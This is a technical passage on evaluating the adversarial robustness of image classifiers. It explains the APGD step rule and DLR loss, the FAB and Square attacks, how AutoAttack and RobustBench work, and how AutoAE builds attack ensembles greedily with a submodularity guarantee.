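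More importantly, the two losses push the logits in different directions. The CW gradient gives equal weight to raising the runner-up's logit and lowering the correct one. At logits of 10, 4, 1 and 0, the DLR gradient is +0.111 for the runner-up, −0.037 for the correct class and −0.074 for the third class. An attack using DLR therefore mainly raises the runner-up's logit, but it also lowers the third class's logit, which does not directly help to change the label. Croce and Hein intended the denominator to favour points where the top two classes are nearly tied and the third is well behind.

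For a targeted attack on a wrong class t, they use

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t(x,y)=-\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With the old denominator, the loss would then be −(10 − 1)/(10 − 1) = −1 and would stay there as long as the order of the classes did not change, so the attack would have no gradient. With the new denominator, the loss in the example is −0.63 when the target is the runner-up, −0.95 when it is the third class and −1.05 when it is the fourth.

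Later work also uses the DLR loss outside PGD. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) uses a slightly modified version in a minimum-norm attack, as the condition an image must meet to count as adversarial.

### How much the step rule and the loss contribute

Croce and Hein tested APGD against PGD on 43 models trained for l-infinity robustness. They ran six versions of PGD, with and without momentum, at step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε. Every attack had 100 iterations and five restarts. On average, PGD was strongest with momentum and a step size of ε/4.

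| Loss | Models on which APGD beat all six versions of PGD | Average robust accuracy, PGD with momentum and ε/4 | Average robust accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 32 of 43 | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| CW | 37 of 43 | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 35 of 43 | 50.47% | 48.53% |

The comparison in the second column is demanding because an evaluator would have to run all six versions to find the best one for each model, which would take six times as much computation as APGD.

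In these averages, the loss matters more than the step rule. Replacing the best fixed step with APGD lowered average robust accuracy by between 0.84 and 1.94 points, while replacing cross-entropy with DLR within APGD lowered it by 5.47. Two networks, one by Atzmon and colleagues and one by Pang and colleagues, account for about half of that 5.47-point drop. The network by Pang and colleagues had 85.58% robust accuracy under cross-entropy and less than 1% under DLR. For most models the choice of loss changes the result by a few points or less, but for a few, a poorly chosen loss makes the evaluation meaningless.

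CW and DLR perform similarly on average, but CW's worst case is much worse. On one network by Wang and Zhang, the best attack with the CW loss left 56.71% robust accuracy, while the best with DLR left 35.15%. CW did not beat DLR by more than five points on any model. Since the sign step ignores scale, DLR's advantage on Wang and Zhang's network probably comes from the direction of its gradient rather than the scale invariance that motivated it. Results on Atzmon and colleagues' network support this explanation. It is the standard example of harmful scaling, yet CW did better on it than DLR, leaving about 40% robust accuracy against 44.50%.

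APGD did worse than PGD mainly on models where the very large step of 2ε worked best. On Zhang and Wang's network, PGD with that step and cross-entropy reduced accuracy to 57.31%, while APGD reduced it only to 62.03%. Croce and Hein suggest that these defences distort the loss so badly that following the gradient closely is a mistake, and that PGD with very large steps does better because it behaves like an "informed random search". APGD starts with the same step size but then reduces it.

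For l2 perturbations, the step rule hardly matters. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was between 69.58% and 69.69% under the six versions of PGD with cross-entropy, and 69.60% under APGD.

APGD's advantage over PGD has also been small on newer l-infinity models. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared the two attacks on 29 of the highest-ranked models in RobustBench. With cross-entropy, the results never differed by more than about 0.4 points, and PGD was slightly better on one model. These models rank highly because they withstood AutoAttack, so few of them are likely to have the distorted loss surfaces on which step size matters most. The main reason to use APGD is therefore to test models whose robustness is in doubt.

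### Constants that someone had to choose

Croce and Hein picked the constants 0.75, 0.22 and 0.03 in APGD rather than deriving them from a theorem, and then kept them fixed. APGD is therefore "parameter-free" only in the sense that users don't have to tune it. The constants may suit new kinds of models less well than the models Croce and Hein had available. The best evidence against this worry is that the same values worked on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and on networks from dozens of research groups, but nearly all of those networks were image classifiers from the same few years.

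Xie and colleagues had to choose such a constant for their own attack, which runs for 100 steps and switches to a second stage partway through. They tried five values for the switching point on six models and chose 25 steps, then reported results on 29 models that included those six. The choice had little effect on one CIFAR-10 network, where the five values gave robust accuracies between 67.72% and 67.79%. The difference was larger on one ImageNet network, where the best value gave 52.82% and the worst 54.43%.

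The DLR loss also needs at least three classes, and its targeted form needs four, because the denominator uses the third-largest logit and, in the targeted form, the fourth. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) encountered this problem with two-class models that decide whether a voter has marked a ballot. Cross-entropy gave zero gradients on these models, and DLR was undefined. Keeping only the numerator of the DLR loss, which is the CW loss, worked. This loses scale invariance, but that matters little for an attack that uses only the direction of the gradient.

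### Later losses and step schedules

Several researchers have since asked whether the DLR denominator helps. In *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022) keep APGD's rule for halving the step but use the unscaled difference between the target class's logit and the correct class's. They compared seven ways of scaling this difference on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, using 20-step PGD. The unscaled difference came first, breaking 5,219 of the 10,000 test images. Targeted DLR came sixth with 5,078, only two of which the unscaled difference had missed. The comparison used one network with ordinary logits, so it does not show how the losses compare on a model with extreme logits.

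Gao and colleagues found a larger gain from attacking one target class at a time. An attack using the CW loss always moves toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and may miss another that would have been easier to reach in the end. On CIFAR-10, attacks succeeded on 48.27% of images with cross-entropy, 49.13% with the CW loss, and 51.36% with the unscaled difference applied to each target class in turn.

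Other researchers kept cross-entropy but corrected for the scale of the logits. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) proposes a variant of PGD that does this. The rescaling that Yu and colleagues tested on Atzmon and colleagues' network comes from an earlier loss called MIFPE, which divides all the logits by the gap between the top two before computing the cross-entropy. In the example, the gap is 6, or 600 after the logits grow a hundredfold, so the rescaled logits are the same in both cases. The correct class gets a probability of about 0.56, and the gradient is far from zero. Unlike DLR, MIFPE works with two classes and uses all the logits.

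Making the top two logits differ by exactly 1 was an empirical choice. Yu and colleagues derived the gap that minimises the bound on rounding error, and they recompute it for each input at every step. For the logits 10, 4, 1 and 0, the best gap is about 1.25, but it makes the relevant weight in the gradient only about 3% larger than a gap of 1 does. This may be why the derived version improved on the original by less than 0.2 points on every model they tested.

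Rounding error was not what limited the attack on a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method called MMA training. The derived loss left 47.05% robust accuracy, only slightly below the 47.69% left by plain cross-entropy, while AutoAttack left 39.76%.

Xie and colleagues use the difference between the highest wrong-class probability and the correct-class probability as the loss. Its gradient is a weighted sum of two cross-entropy gradients, one moving the image away from the correct class and the other towards the strongest wrong class. This loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy, CW and DLR on all 29 of their models, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. It suits well-behaved models, but it is a poor choice for catching a model whose logits are very large, because its gradient can again vanish. With logits of 1000, 400, 100 and 0, for example, the correct probability rounds to 1 and the others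 to 0, and both parts of the gradient become zero.

There are also simpler alternatives to APGD's checkpoints. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) describes two schedules that start from the same step of 2ε but reduce it at predetermined times, regardless of the loss. One, from an attack called GAMA-PGD, divides the step by ten at iteration 60 and again at iteration 85. The other lowers the step to zero along a cosine curve, twice in 100 iterations. Like APGD, these schedules leave the user nothing to set. Yu and colleagues used a single cosine curve with APGD's momentum of 0.75, and in 100 iterations they reduced the accuracy of one leading CIFAR-10 network to 65.95%. AutoAttack reduced it to 65.87% with at least 4,900 iterations, which suggests that an attack on a model like this can do without the checkpoints.

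### No loss is best on every model

Evaluators still use cross-entropy despite its known flaw. On seven of the eleven ImageNet models that Xie and colleagues tested, APGD found more adversarial examples with cross-entropy than with untargeted DLR. Cross-entropy also did better in all nine of Croce and Hein's tests of randomised classifiers. In one of these, it reduced robust accuracy to 7.19%, compared with 12.63% for DLR. A randomised classifier can correctly classify a narrowly misclassified input the next time it runs, so an attack has to cause misclassification by a wide margin. Cross-entropy does this by continuing to lower the model's confidence in the correct class after the predicted label has changed.

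Neither loss helps when the gradient carries no useful information. A defence by Xiao and colleagues makes the classifier's output jump abruptly as the image changes. Its robust accuracy was 39.99% under APGD with cross-entropy and 32.34% under APGD with targeted DLR, but only 20.44% under an attack that uses no gradients.

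## The four attacks in AutoAttack and what each adds

AutoAttack runs APGD twice, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the targeted DLR loss. It also runs the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which looks for the smallest input change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which makes random changes to the input and uses only the model's output scores. Croce and Hein had helped develop both FAB and Square Attack before they built AutoAttack.

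### FAB: following the decision boundary

A classifier's answer changes where the correct class and some other class have equal logits. This boundary is curved, but close to any given image it is often nearly flat. FAB uses gradients to estimate where a flat boundary would lie, moves the image there and repeats from the new position. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, estimate the l-infinity distance from an image x to the boundary with class i as

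$$d_i(x)=\frac{|z_i(x)-z_y(x)|}{\|\nabla_x z_i(x)-\nabla_x z_y(x)\|_1}$$

where y is the correct class and the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If every pixel moves by a small amount d in its most harmful direction, the gap between the two logits shrinks by d times that sum. The ratio is therefore the value of d at which the gap closes.

Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the runner-up 4 and a third class 1. The gap to the runner-up is 6, and if the entries of its gradient sum to 200, the estimated distance is 6/200, or 0.030. The gap to the third class is 9, but if the entries of its gradient sum to 360, the estimated distance is 0.025. FAB then moves toward the third class, although its logit is lower than the runner-up's. Multiplying all the logits by 100 turns 6/200 into 600/20,000, which is still 0.030, so the large logits that stop a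 cross-entropy attack do not affect FAB.

Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the logits and gradients at the current image and pick the nearest estimated boundary.
2. Find the point on that boundary closest to the current image, and the point on it closest to the original image, keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1.
3. Move to a weighted average of the two points, going slightly past the boundary.
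4. If the model now gives a wrong answer, record the image if it is the closest adversarial example so far, then go 10% of the way back towards the original.

On CIFAR-10, the point closest to the original gets at most 10% of the weight in step 3, and the overshoot is 5%. DeepFool, an older attack, also treats the boundary as flat, but it doesn't bias its steps towards the original, and it stops at the first misclassified image.

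Step 4 moves back toward the original because an adversarial example may be too far from it to count. For example, one at a distance of 0.040 is outside the usual budget of 8/255, or about 0.031. FAB moves back to 0.036 and searches for the boundary again from there, and further rounds may bring the distance under the limit. After the last iteration, three quick interpolations between the best adversarial example and the original reduce the distance a little more.

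Croce and Hein tested FAB on the network by Pang and colleagues, which kept 90.2% robust accuracy against PGD with cross-entropy loss. Dividing the logits by a million lowered that figure to 12.9% or 2.5%, depending on PGD's step size. FAB reduced robust accuracy to 0.3% on the original network, without rescaling the logits or requiring a choice of step size.

Each FAB iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, compared with one of each for PGD, but PGD needs a new run for each budget and FAB does not. With 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 12,093 seconds, while PGD took 31,900 seconds to cover five budgets. Across MNIST and CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy under FAB was 0.6 points lower than under PGD for l-infinity and more than nine points lower for l2, partly because PGD did badly on an MNIST network with masked gradients.

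Finding the nearest boundary requires a gradient for every class, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes. AutoAttack uses a targeted version that moves toward the boundary with one chosen class at a time. Any wrong answer counts as a success, even if it isn't the target.

### Square Attack: random search with squares

Square Attack never computes or estimates a gradient. *Square Attack* (2019), by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, describes it as a black-box attack that changes square patches at random positions. For l-infinity perturbations, it works as follows:

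1. Divide the image into vertical stripes one pixel wide, and raise or lower each colour channel of each stripe by ε, choosing the direction at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, set the whole square to either ε above or ε below the original values.
3. Run the model on the result. Keep the change if the correct class's lead over the best wrong class has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
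4. Repeat with gradually smaller squares until the label changes or the query budget runs out.

Square Attack always shifts each colour value by the full budget, up or down, unless that would take the value below 0 or above 1. The search therefore considers two settings per colour value instead of the 17 that a budget of 8/255 allows. Squares suit convolutional networks because each filter covers a small square neighbourhood. A uniform patch pushes many neighbouring filters in the same direction, whereas scattered single-pixel changes tend to cancel out.

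In AutoAttack, Square Attack's first squares cover 80% of the image, so on CIFAR-10 they are 29 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image. The squares shrink on a schedule designed for 10,000 queries, but AutoAttack stops at 5,000, so it never reaches the smallest ones.

A jagged loss surface is less of a problem for Square Attack than for PGD. PGD follows the gradient even when it points the wrong way, while Square Attack compares the scores before and after each change and discards changes that don't help. Many proposed changes fail, so the attack needs many queries. It also needs scores that respond to small changes, because otherwise it can't tell which squares help.

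### How AutoAttack combines them

AutoAttack runs its component attacks in the order below. The query counts follow from the settings.

| Component attack | Setting | Most queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | One run of 100 iterations | About 200 |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 100 iterations for each of nine target classes | About 1,800 |
| Targeted FAB | 100 iterations for each of nine target classes | About 2,700 |
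| Square Attack | One run | 5,000 |

AutoAttack makes about 9,700 queries on an image that withstands all four attacks, more than half of them in Square Attack. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only nine of the 999 on ImageNet.

Croce and Hein chose the targeted versions after comparing them with untargeted ones that had five random restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, targeting lowered robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests of APGD with DLR and 29 of 32 tests of FAB. The largest reduction was on a network by Kim and Wang, where robust accuracy was 35.93% under targeted APGD and 48.41% under untargeted APGD. On MNIST the untargeted versions usually did better, but Square Attack beat them there. Croce and Hein kept APGD with cross-entropy untargeted because researchers commonly use cross-entropy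 that way and it works best on randomised models.

### The variant for randomised models

A randomised model gives a different gradient each time, so a single gradient may mostly reflect chance. Expectation over Transformation (EoT), a technique by Anish Athalye and colleagues, averages over the randomness. AutoAttack's variant for randomised models computes the gradient 20 times at the same point and steps in the direction of

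$$g=\frac{1}{20}\sum_{k=1}^{20}\nabla_x L\big(f_{r_k}(x),\,y\big)$$

where r_k is the model's random choice on run k. If the runs are independent, averaging 20 of them reduces the noise by a factor of √20, or about 4.5, at 20 times the cost.

AutoAttack's variant for randomized defenses runs untargeted APGD twice, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the DLR loss. It omits FAB because FAB's adversarial examples lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random change in the model can make them fail. Square Attack keeps a change only if it helps on average over 20 forward passes, and it runs for 1,000 iterations instead of 5,000.

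In each of nine tests of randomised models, Croce and Hein found lower robust accuracy than the published figure, and in seven the difference was more than 10 percentage points. One defence by Yang and colleagues had 18.2% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with the published 40.8%.

Even when it averages gradients, AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run of the model, as Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix*, a modified version of the code. The attack may therefore keep an image that the model usually classifies correctly over one that fools it more often.

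### The 2020 evaluation

Croce and Hein published AutoAttack with tests of 49 deterministic models, mostly from recent conference papers. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the published figure for all but one model. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models, and more than 30 for eight of those. Some published figures came from only part of the test set, so small gaps mean little, but sampling can't explain gaps of 30 points. The tests left out defences whose inventors did not reply or could not supply a model.

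Most of these corrections did not need an ensemble. APGD with targeted DLR alone fell below the published figure for 45 of the 49 models, FAB for 39, APGD with cross-entropy for 21 and Square Attack for 17. The weakness of relying on one attack shows up in its worst result. For each attack, Croce and Hein looked for the model on which it fell furthest short of the best of the four:

| Attack | Model with the worst result | Robust accuracy under this attack | Under the best attack | Shortfall in points |
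|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with targeted DLR | Xiao and colleagues | 32.34% | 20.44% | 11.9 |
| Targeted FAB | Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 20.44% | 58.8 |
| Square Attack | Chan and colleagues | 71.43% | 0.53% | 70.9 |
| APGD with cross-entropy | Pang and colleagues | 89.48% | 0.00% | 89.5 |

The entry for Square Attack understates its worst shortfall because it omits an earlier defence by Pang and colleagues, which combines several networks and which Croce and Hein tested at a smaller budget. Without adversarial training, this defence kept 88.55% accuracy under Square Attack and 0.01% under APGD with targeted DLR. Square Attack's worst shortfall is therefore about 88.5 points, almost as large as that of cross-entropy.

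Three CIFAR-10 networks from the evaluation show how differently the four attacks can combine:

| | Carmon and colleagues | Wang and Zhang | Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.69% | 92.82% | 79.28% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 61.74% | 69.62% | 39.99% |
| APGD with targeted DLR | 59.54% | 29.73% | 32.34% |
| Targeted FAB | 60.12% | 29.10% | 79.28% |
| Square Attack | 66.63% | 66.77% | 20.44% |
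| All four | 59.53% | 26.93% | 18.50% |
| Published figure | 62.5% | 66.9% | 52.4% |

On the network by Carmon and colleagues, adding the other three attacks to APGD with targeted DLR breaks only one more image out of 10,000.

APGD with cross-entropy and Square Attack both leave Wang and Zhang's network with roughly its published robust accuracy of 66.9%, so an evaluator who ran only those two would have found nothing wrong with that figure. The only warning sign is that Square Attack, a black-box attack, lowers accuracy slightly more than the white-box APGD. FAB and APGD with targeted DLR each reduce accuracy to less than half the published figure.

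The defence by Xiao and colleagues keeps only the k largest activations in each layer of the network. A tiny change to the image can alter which ones it keeps and so make the output jump. FAB, which uses gradients to estimate where the decision boundary lies, broke no images. Square Attack broke the most, but the gradient-based attacks other than FAB broke 194 images that it missed.

The ensemble's 18.50% estimate of this network's robust accuracy was still much too high because it came from running Square Attack only once. When Croce and colleagues gave the attack 30 random restarts, robust accuracy fell to 7.40%.

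### The 2025 ablation

Melis and colleagues asked how much of AutoAttack an evaluator needs for newer models. They ran it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and recorded the results after each attack. Three of their models are ordinary robust networks from RobustBench: two convolutional networks trained on extra synthetic images, and a vision transformer called XCiT-L12. The fourth is a ResNet-18 that uses the defence by Xiao and colleagues. At the usual l-infinity budget, with random starting points, the attack success rates were:

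| After running | WideResNet-28-10 | PreActResNet-18 | XCiT-L12 | ResNet-18 with masked gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | 28.6% | 38.8% | 40.0% | 65.6% |
| and APGD with targeted DLR | 32.2% | 41.4% | 41.9% | 76.7% |
| and targeted FAB | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 76.7% |
| and Square Attack | 32.2% | 41.4% | 42.0% | 86.3% |
| Average queries after the two APGD attacks | 1,440 | 1,260 | 1,261 | 610 |
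| Average queries after all four | 6,683 | 5,791 | 5,746 | 1,766 |

On the three ordinary models, adding FAB and Square Attack broke at most one more image in 1,000 but more than quadrupled the number of queries. The same was true for l2. On the ResNet-18 with masked gradients, FAB again added nothing, but Square Attack raised the success rate by 9.6 percentage points.

These success rates include images that the models got wrong before any attack. Melis and colleagues divide successes by all samples, which leaves open whether an image that was already wrong counts as a success. RobustBench's figures show that it does. The WideResNet's robust accuracy there is 67.31%, close to 100 minus 32.2, and the other two ordinary models match in the same way. Its accuracy without attack is 92.44%, so about 7.6 of the 32.2 points come from mistakes it makes without an attack. These images count from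 the start, so they don't affect the contribution of each later attack.

Melis and colleagues recommend the two APGD attacks for standard robust models and the full ensemble where an evaluator suspects masked gradients. But Square Attack, which only the full ensemble includes, is one of the main ways to discover masked gradients. Their data suggest that an evaluator could compromise by running it on a small random sample of the images that survive the other three attacks. On the ResNet-18, Square Attack broke 96 of 233 such images, so the chance that it would break none of 20 chosen at random is about 1 in 40,000. On the WideResNet, testing 20 survivors instead of all 678 would reduce the computation for Square Attack by 97%. A sample of 20 would catch masking as strong as the ResNet-18's but could easily miss a mild case.

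The ablation also showed that EoT made almost no difference. This is weak evidence about randomised models, because all four networks are deterministic and averaging identical gradients changes nothing. The option as tested also raised the first attack's average query count only from 196 to 197, whereas averaging 20 gradients at each step would have multiplied it.

### When diversity helps

Croce and Hein argue for combining different attacks because some models defeat particular attacks but never all of them, and because attacks with similar scores may succeed on different images. Their argument depends on several premises that hold only for some models.

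AutoAttack is based on the assumption that no single attack is reliable enough to use alone. This clearly holds across the 49 models, since even the most dependable attack fell 11.9 points short on one of them. It is much less true for models with ordinary adversarial training. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 networks at a budget of 8/255, and APGD with targeted DLR was the best single attack on each of the 18 most robust. It also matched the whole ensemble on all six models trained for l2 robustness. But the best attack on photographs isn't always the best on other images. On MNIST, Square Attack came first on eight of the nine networks and tied for first on the other.

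Another premise is that the attacks fail for different reasons, so that at least one works on every model. Large logits stop cross-entropy but not DLR or FAB, and misleading gradients hamper all three but not Square Attack. However, the four are less diverse than they look, because three of them use gradients. Against a model with badly masked gradients, the result depends mainly on Square Attack, a black-box attack with 5,000 queries. Square Attack exposed this problem in the defence by Xiao and colleagues but did not show its full extent.

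The claim that attacks with similar scores can succeed on different images applies to even fewer models. Among the same 25 CIFAR-10 networks, the ensemble beat its best member by more than half a point on only five, and on 14 the gain was below 0.1 points. The published figures for all five were more than 20 points too high, so combining attacks image by image made the most difference on models whose original evaluations were badly wrong.

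Running all four attacks makes sense only if the extra compute has no better use. The queries that FAB and Square Attack use on an ordinary model could instead go to more restarts of APGD. An evaluator who knew what kind of model they had could choose attacks to suit it, but a public benchmark usually has to test models before anyone knows their kind, which favours a fixed and varied set of attacks.

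### RobustBench

RobustBench uses AutoAttack as the standard test for its rankings. The budgets are 8/255 for l-infinity on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, 4/255 on ImageNet and 0.5 for l2 on CIFAR-10. Each ranking uses a single budget, although the order of models can change at another. To enter, a defence needs a public paper and its inventors have to share the trained model, so that the maintainers can run the attacks themselves. Croce and colleagues admit only models that meet three conditions:

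- The gradients with respect to the input are generally not zero. This rules out models that round their inputs, for which black-box attacks are only a weaker substitute.
- The model gives the same output every time. Croce and colleagues warn that EoT is often effective on randomised models but may not be enough.
- The model does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

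Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules and have no mathematical guarantee often make attacks harder without adding much robustness. They accept that the rules may bias the ranking and promise to relax them if a reliable standard test appears. AutoAttack performs well on RobustBench partly because the rules exclude many of the models on which all four attacks might fail.

As a further safeguard, AutoAttack prints a warning if Square Attack, run after the white-box attacks, lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points. Croce and colleagues added the warning after seeing the results for the defence by Xiao and colleagues. RobustBench also invites outside researchers to submit stronger attacks. It ranks models by their lowest known robust accuracy, which it lists next to AutoAttack's figure.

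In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 models for l-infinity robustness on CIFAR-10, none newer than 2024. The top model, trained on 300 million synthetic images, had a robust accuracy of 73.71%. For 82 of the 98 models, the lowest known robust accuracy equals AutoAttack's figure, and for another 11 it is lower by at most 0.13 percentage points. This agreement does not prove that AutoAttack is nearly exact, because perhaps nobody has submitted a stronger attack for many of the models.

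The other five entries show larger errors:

| Model | AutoAttack | Best known | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS | 70.08% | 69.71% | 0.37 |
| MeanSparse, WideResNet-94-16 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 2.18 |
| MeanSparse, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 3.14 |
| Stable neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 7.08 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 18.50% | 7.40% | 11.10 |

The stable neural ODE adds a block based on differential equations to an existing robust network. On AutoAttack's figures alone it would rank fifth, but it ranks 16th because adversarial examples computed on the existing network also fooled the new one. MeanSparse modifies a trained network by removing small variations in its internal features around their mean. This interferes with gradients, and a version of APGD that replaces this removal with a smooth approximation found more adversarial examples. RobustBench marks AutoAttack's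 results for the neural ODE and for the defence by Xiao and colleagues as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. The warning depends on Square Attack beating the gradient-based attacks, so it cannot flag a defence that resists both.

Readers can miss these corrections. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 models from four RobustBench rankings with ordinary networks. It finds that robust CIFAR-10 models in the l-infinity ranking are on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. It also names the larger MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, at 75.28%, but that figure comes from AutoAttack, and the model ranks second under the stronger attack. In RobustBench's CIFAR-100 results, another MeanSparse model also leads under AutoAttack, with 44.78%, but drops to second place, with 42.25%, under the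 attack adapted to it.

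## Choosing the attacks and dividing the compute automatically

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's four attacks and the length of each run by hand. Their division of compute suits some models badly. Melis and colleagues found that on ordinary robust networks, most of the compute goes to FAB and Square Attack, which break almost no inputs that the other attacks haven't already broken. Some evaluators who are short of compute trim the ensemble themselves. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) left out FAB and cut the attack steps from 100 to 40, and its accuracies came out about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. The paper treats comparisons between models as unaffected because every model faced the same settings. That holds only if the weaker test misses about the same number of adversarial examples on each model.

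Other researchers have automated the choice of which attacks to run and for how long, given a pool of attacks and a limit on the total number of iterations.

### AutoAE's greedy rule

Liu and colleagues built AutoAE, a program that assembles an ensemble from a pool of attacks. The ensemble is a list of runs, each pairing an attack with a number of iterations. A good list has a high success rate, which is the share of images that at least one run breaks, and a low average number of iterations before an image breaks.

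Finding the best list is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves large cases quickly. AutoAE therefore builds the list greedily. It starts with an empty ensemble E and repeatedly adds the run that breaks the most new images per iteration. With Q for the success rate, a for an attack and t for its number of iterations, it picks the run with the largest value of

$$\frac{Q(E\cup\{(a,t)\})-Q(E)}{t}$$

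Suppose there are 100 images and three attacks, each of which can run for 50 or 100 iterations:

| Run | Images broken alone | Per iteration | New images once A has run for 50 iterations | Per iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 50 iterations | 30 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| A, 100 iterations | 36 | 0.36 | 6 | 0.06 |
| B, 50 iterations | 20 | 0.40 | 8 | 0.16 |
| B, 100 iterations | 38 | 0.38 | 18 | 0.18 |
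| C, 50 iterations | 24 | 0.48 | 4 | 0.08 |
| C, 100 iterations | 28 | 0.28 | 6 | 0.06 |

In the first round, AutoAE picks 50 iterations of A, although 100 iterations of B would break more images. In the second round, it picks 100 iterations of B. C is stronger than B over 50 iterations, but A has already broken 20 of the 24 images that C can break. The ensemble now breaks 48 images in 150 iterations. AutoAE repeats this process until no run breaks a new image or the next run would exceed the limit.

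The program runs every attack once at each length and records which images each run succeeded on. It then uses those records to work out how every candidate ensemble would perform, without testing each one on the model.

AutoAE counts all 100 iterations of the longer run of A as compute, although A has already run for 50. This makes sense for APGD, because a run of 100 iterations does not continue a run of 50. At the end, AutoAE deletes any run if the list also contains a longer run of the same attack. Liu and colleagues say that this does not weaken the ensemble, which is true if the longer run breaks every image that the shorter one broke. With APGD, that is likely but not certain. Scionis and colleagues apply a similar rule to whole robustness curves, but count only the queries that a longer run adds.

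### Diminishing returns and what they guarantee

A greedy rule can go badly wrong if some attacks are useful only in combination. In an attack ensemble this cannot happen, because the success rate is submodular, the mathematical term for diminishing returns. If an ensemble F contains every attack in E and possibly more, then adding a further attack a gains at most as much for F as for E:

$$Q(F\cup\{a\})-Q(F)\ \le\ Q(E\cup\{a\})-Q(E)$$

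Adding a to F gains an image only if a breaks it and no attack in F does. Every attack in E is also in F, so no attack in E breaks that image either, and adding a to E gains it too. The inequality therefore holds for each image, and averaging over the images gives it for Q.

Submodularity limits how far the greedy rule can fall behind. Let T be the number of iterations that AutoAE's ensemble uses and Q* the best success rate that any ensemble from the same pool can reach in T iterations. If AutoAE added this whole optimal ensemble to its current one, the gain would be at most the sum of what its runs would gain separately. At least one of those runs must therefore gain as much per iteration as the optimal ensemble does on average, and AutoAE picks a run that is at least as good. Since the optimal ensemble would close the remaining gap in T iterations, a round of t_j iterations closes at least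 the fraction t_j/T of it. If Δ_j is the gap before round j, then

$$\Delta_{j+1}\le\Big(1-\frac{t_j}{T}\Big)\Delta_j$$

The gap starts at Q*, and the lengths of the m rounds add up to T. The product of the m factors is largest when all rounds are equally long, so the final gap is at most

$$Q^*\Big(1-\frac1m\Big)^m<\frac{Q^*}{e}$$

AutoAE's success rate is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible. Guaranteeing any larger fraction is NP-hard for the general form of this problem. Liu and colleagues state that the expected compute is at most four times the lowest possible.

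Both guarantees have limits. If the best ensemble could break 50% of the images, AutoAE might break only 31.6%, and the evaluator would report 68.4% robust accuracy instead of 50%. The result on cost assumes unlimited iterations, but Liu and colleagues limited them to 1,000 in their experiments. It also makes sense only for images that the pool can break, because an image that never breaks has an infinite cost.

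The guarantees compare AutoAE's ensemble only with the best ensemble from the same pool of attacks, so they don't bound the gap between the measured and true robust accuracy. They also apply only to the defence and images that AutoAE used to build the ensemble, so only tests can show whether it still works on a new defence.

### How AutoAE's ensembles performed on new defences

The pool contained 11 attacks. Five were for l-infinity perturbations: APGD with the cross-entropy loss, APGD with DLR, FAB, an attack with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and MultiTargeted, which targets one wrong class after another. The other six were DDN, a minimum-norm attack, and the l2 versions of the first five. Each attack had eight possible lengths and a single start.

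Liu and colleagues built one ensemble for l-infinity and one for l2, each using 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images and an adversarially trained network. They chose dated networks, which ranked 49th and 14th on RobustBench at the time, to see whether the ensembles would also work against stronger models. AutoAE took seven rounds for l-infinity and kept four attacks after deletions. For l2, it took five rounds and kept three.

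With so few attacks, Liu and colleagues could also have searched exhaustively for the best success rate. Five attacks that can each run at eight lengths or not at all give 59,049 combinations, and scoring each combination from the stored results takes little compute. The search would have shown how close the greedy choice came to the best possible result, which is more informative than a guarantee of 63%.

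They then ran the two ensembles unchanged on 45 highly ranked RobustBench defences. In 29 cases, robust accuracy was lower than the best figure known at the time, but for 22 of these the difference was less than 0.1 percentage points. On the top l-infinity model, robust accuracy was 66.58% under AutoAttack and 66.53% under AutoAE's ensemble, a difference of five images in 10,000. On 11 of the 15 l2 models, the ensemble exactly matched the best known figure.

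A few differences were larger. On one l2 model, robust accuracy fell from 67.68% to 64.40%, and on one ImageNet model from 26.24% to 24.80%. It fell by at least 0.18 points on all five ImageNet models. For the other models, the main benefit is less computation, since the ensembles reach about the same result as AutoAttack with at most 1,000 iterations. AutoAE's adversarial examples also transferred better to other networks. In six tests, they left the target network's accuracy 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than AutoAttack's examples did.

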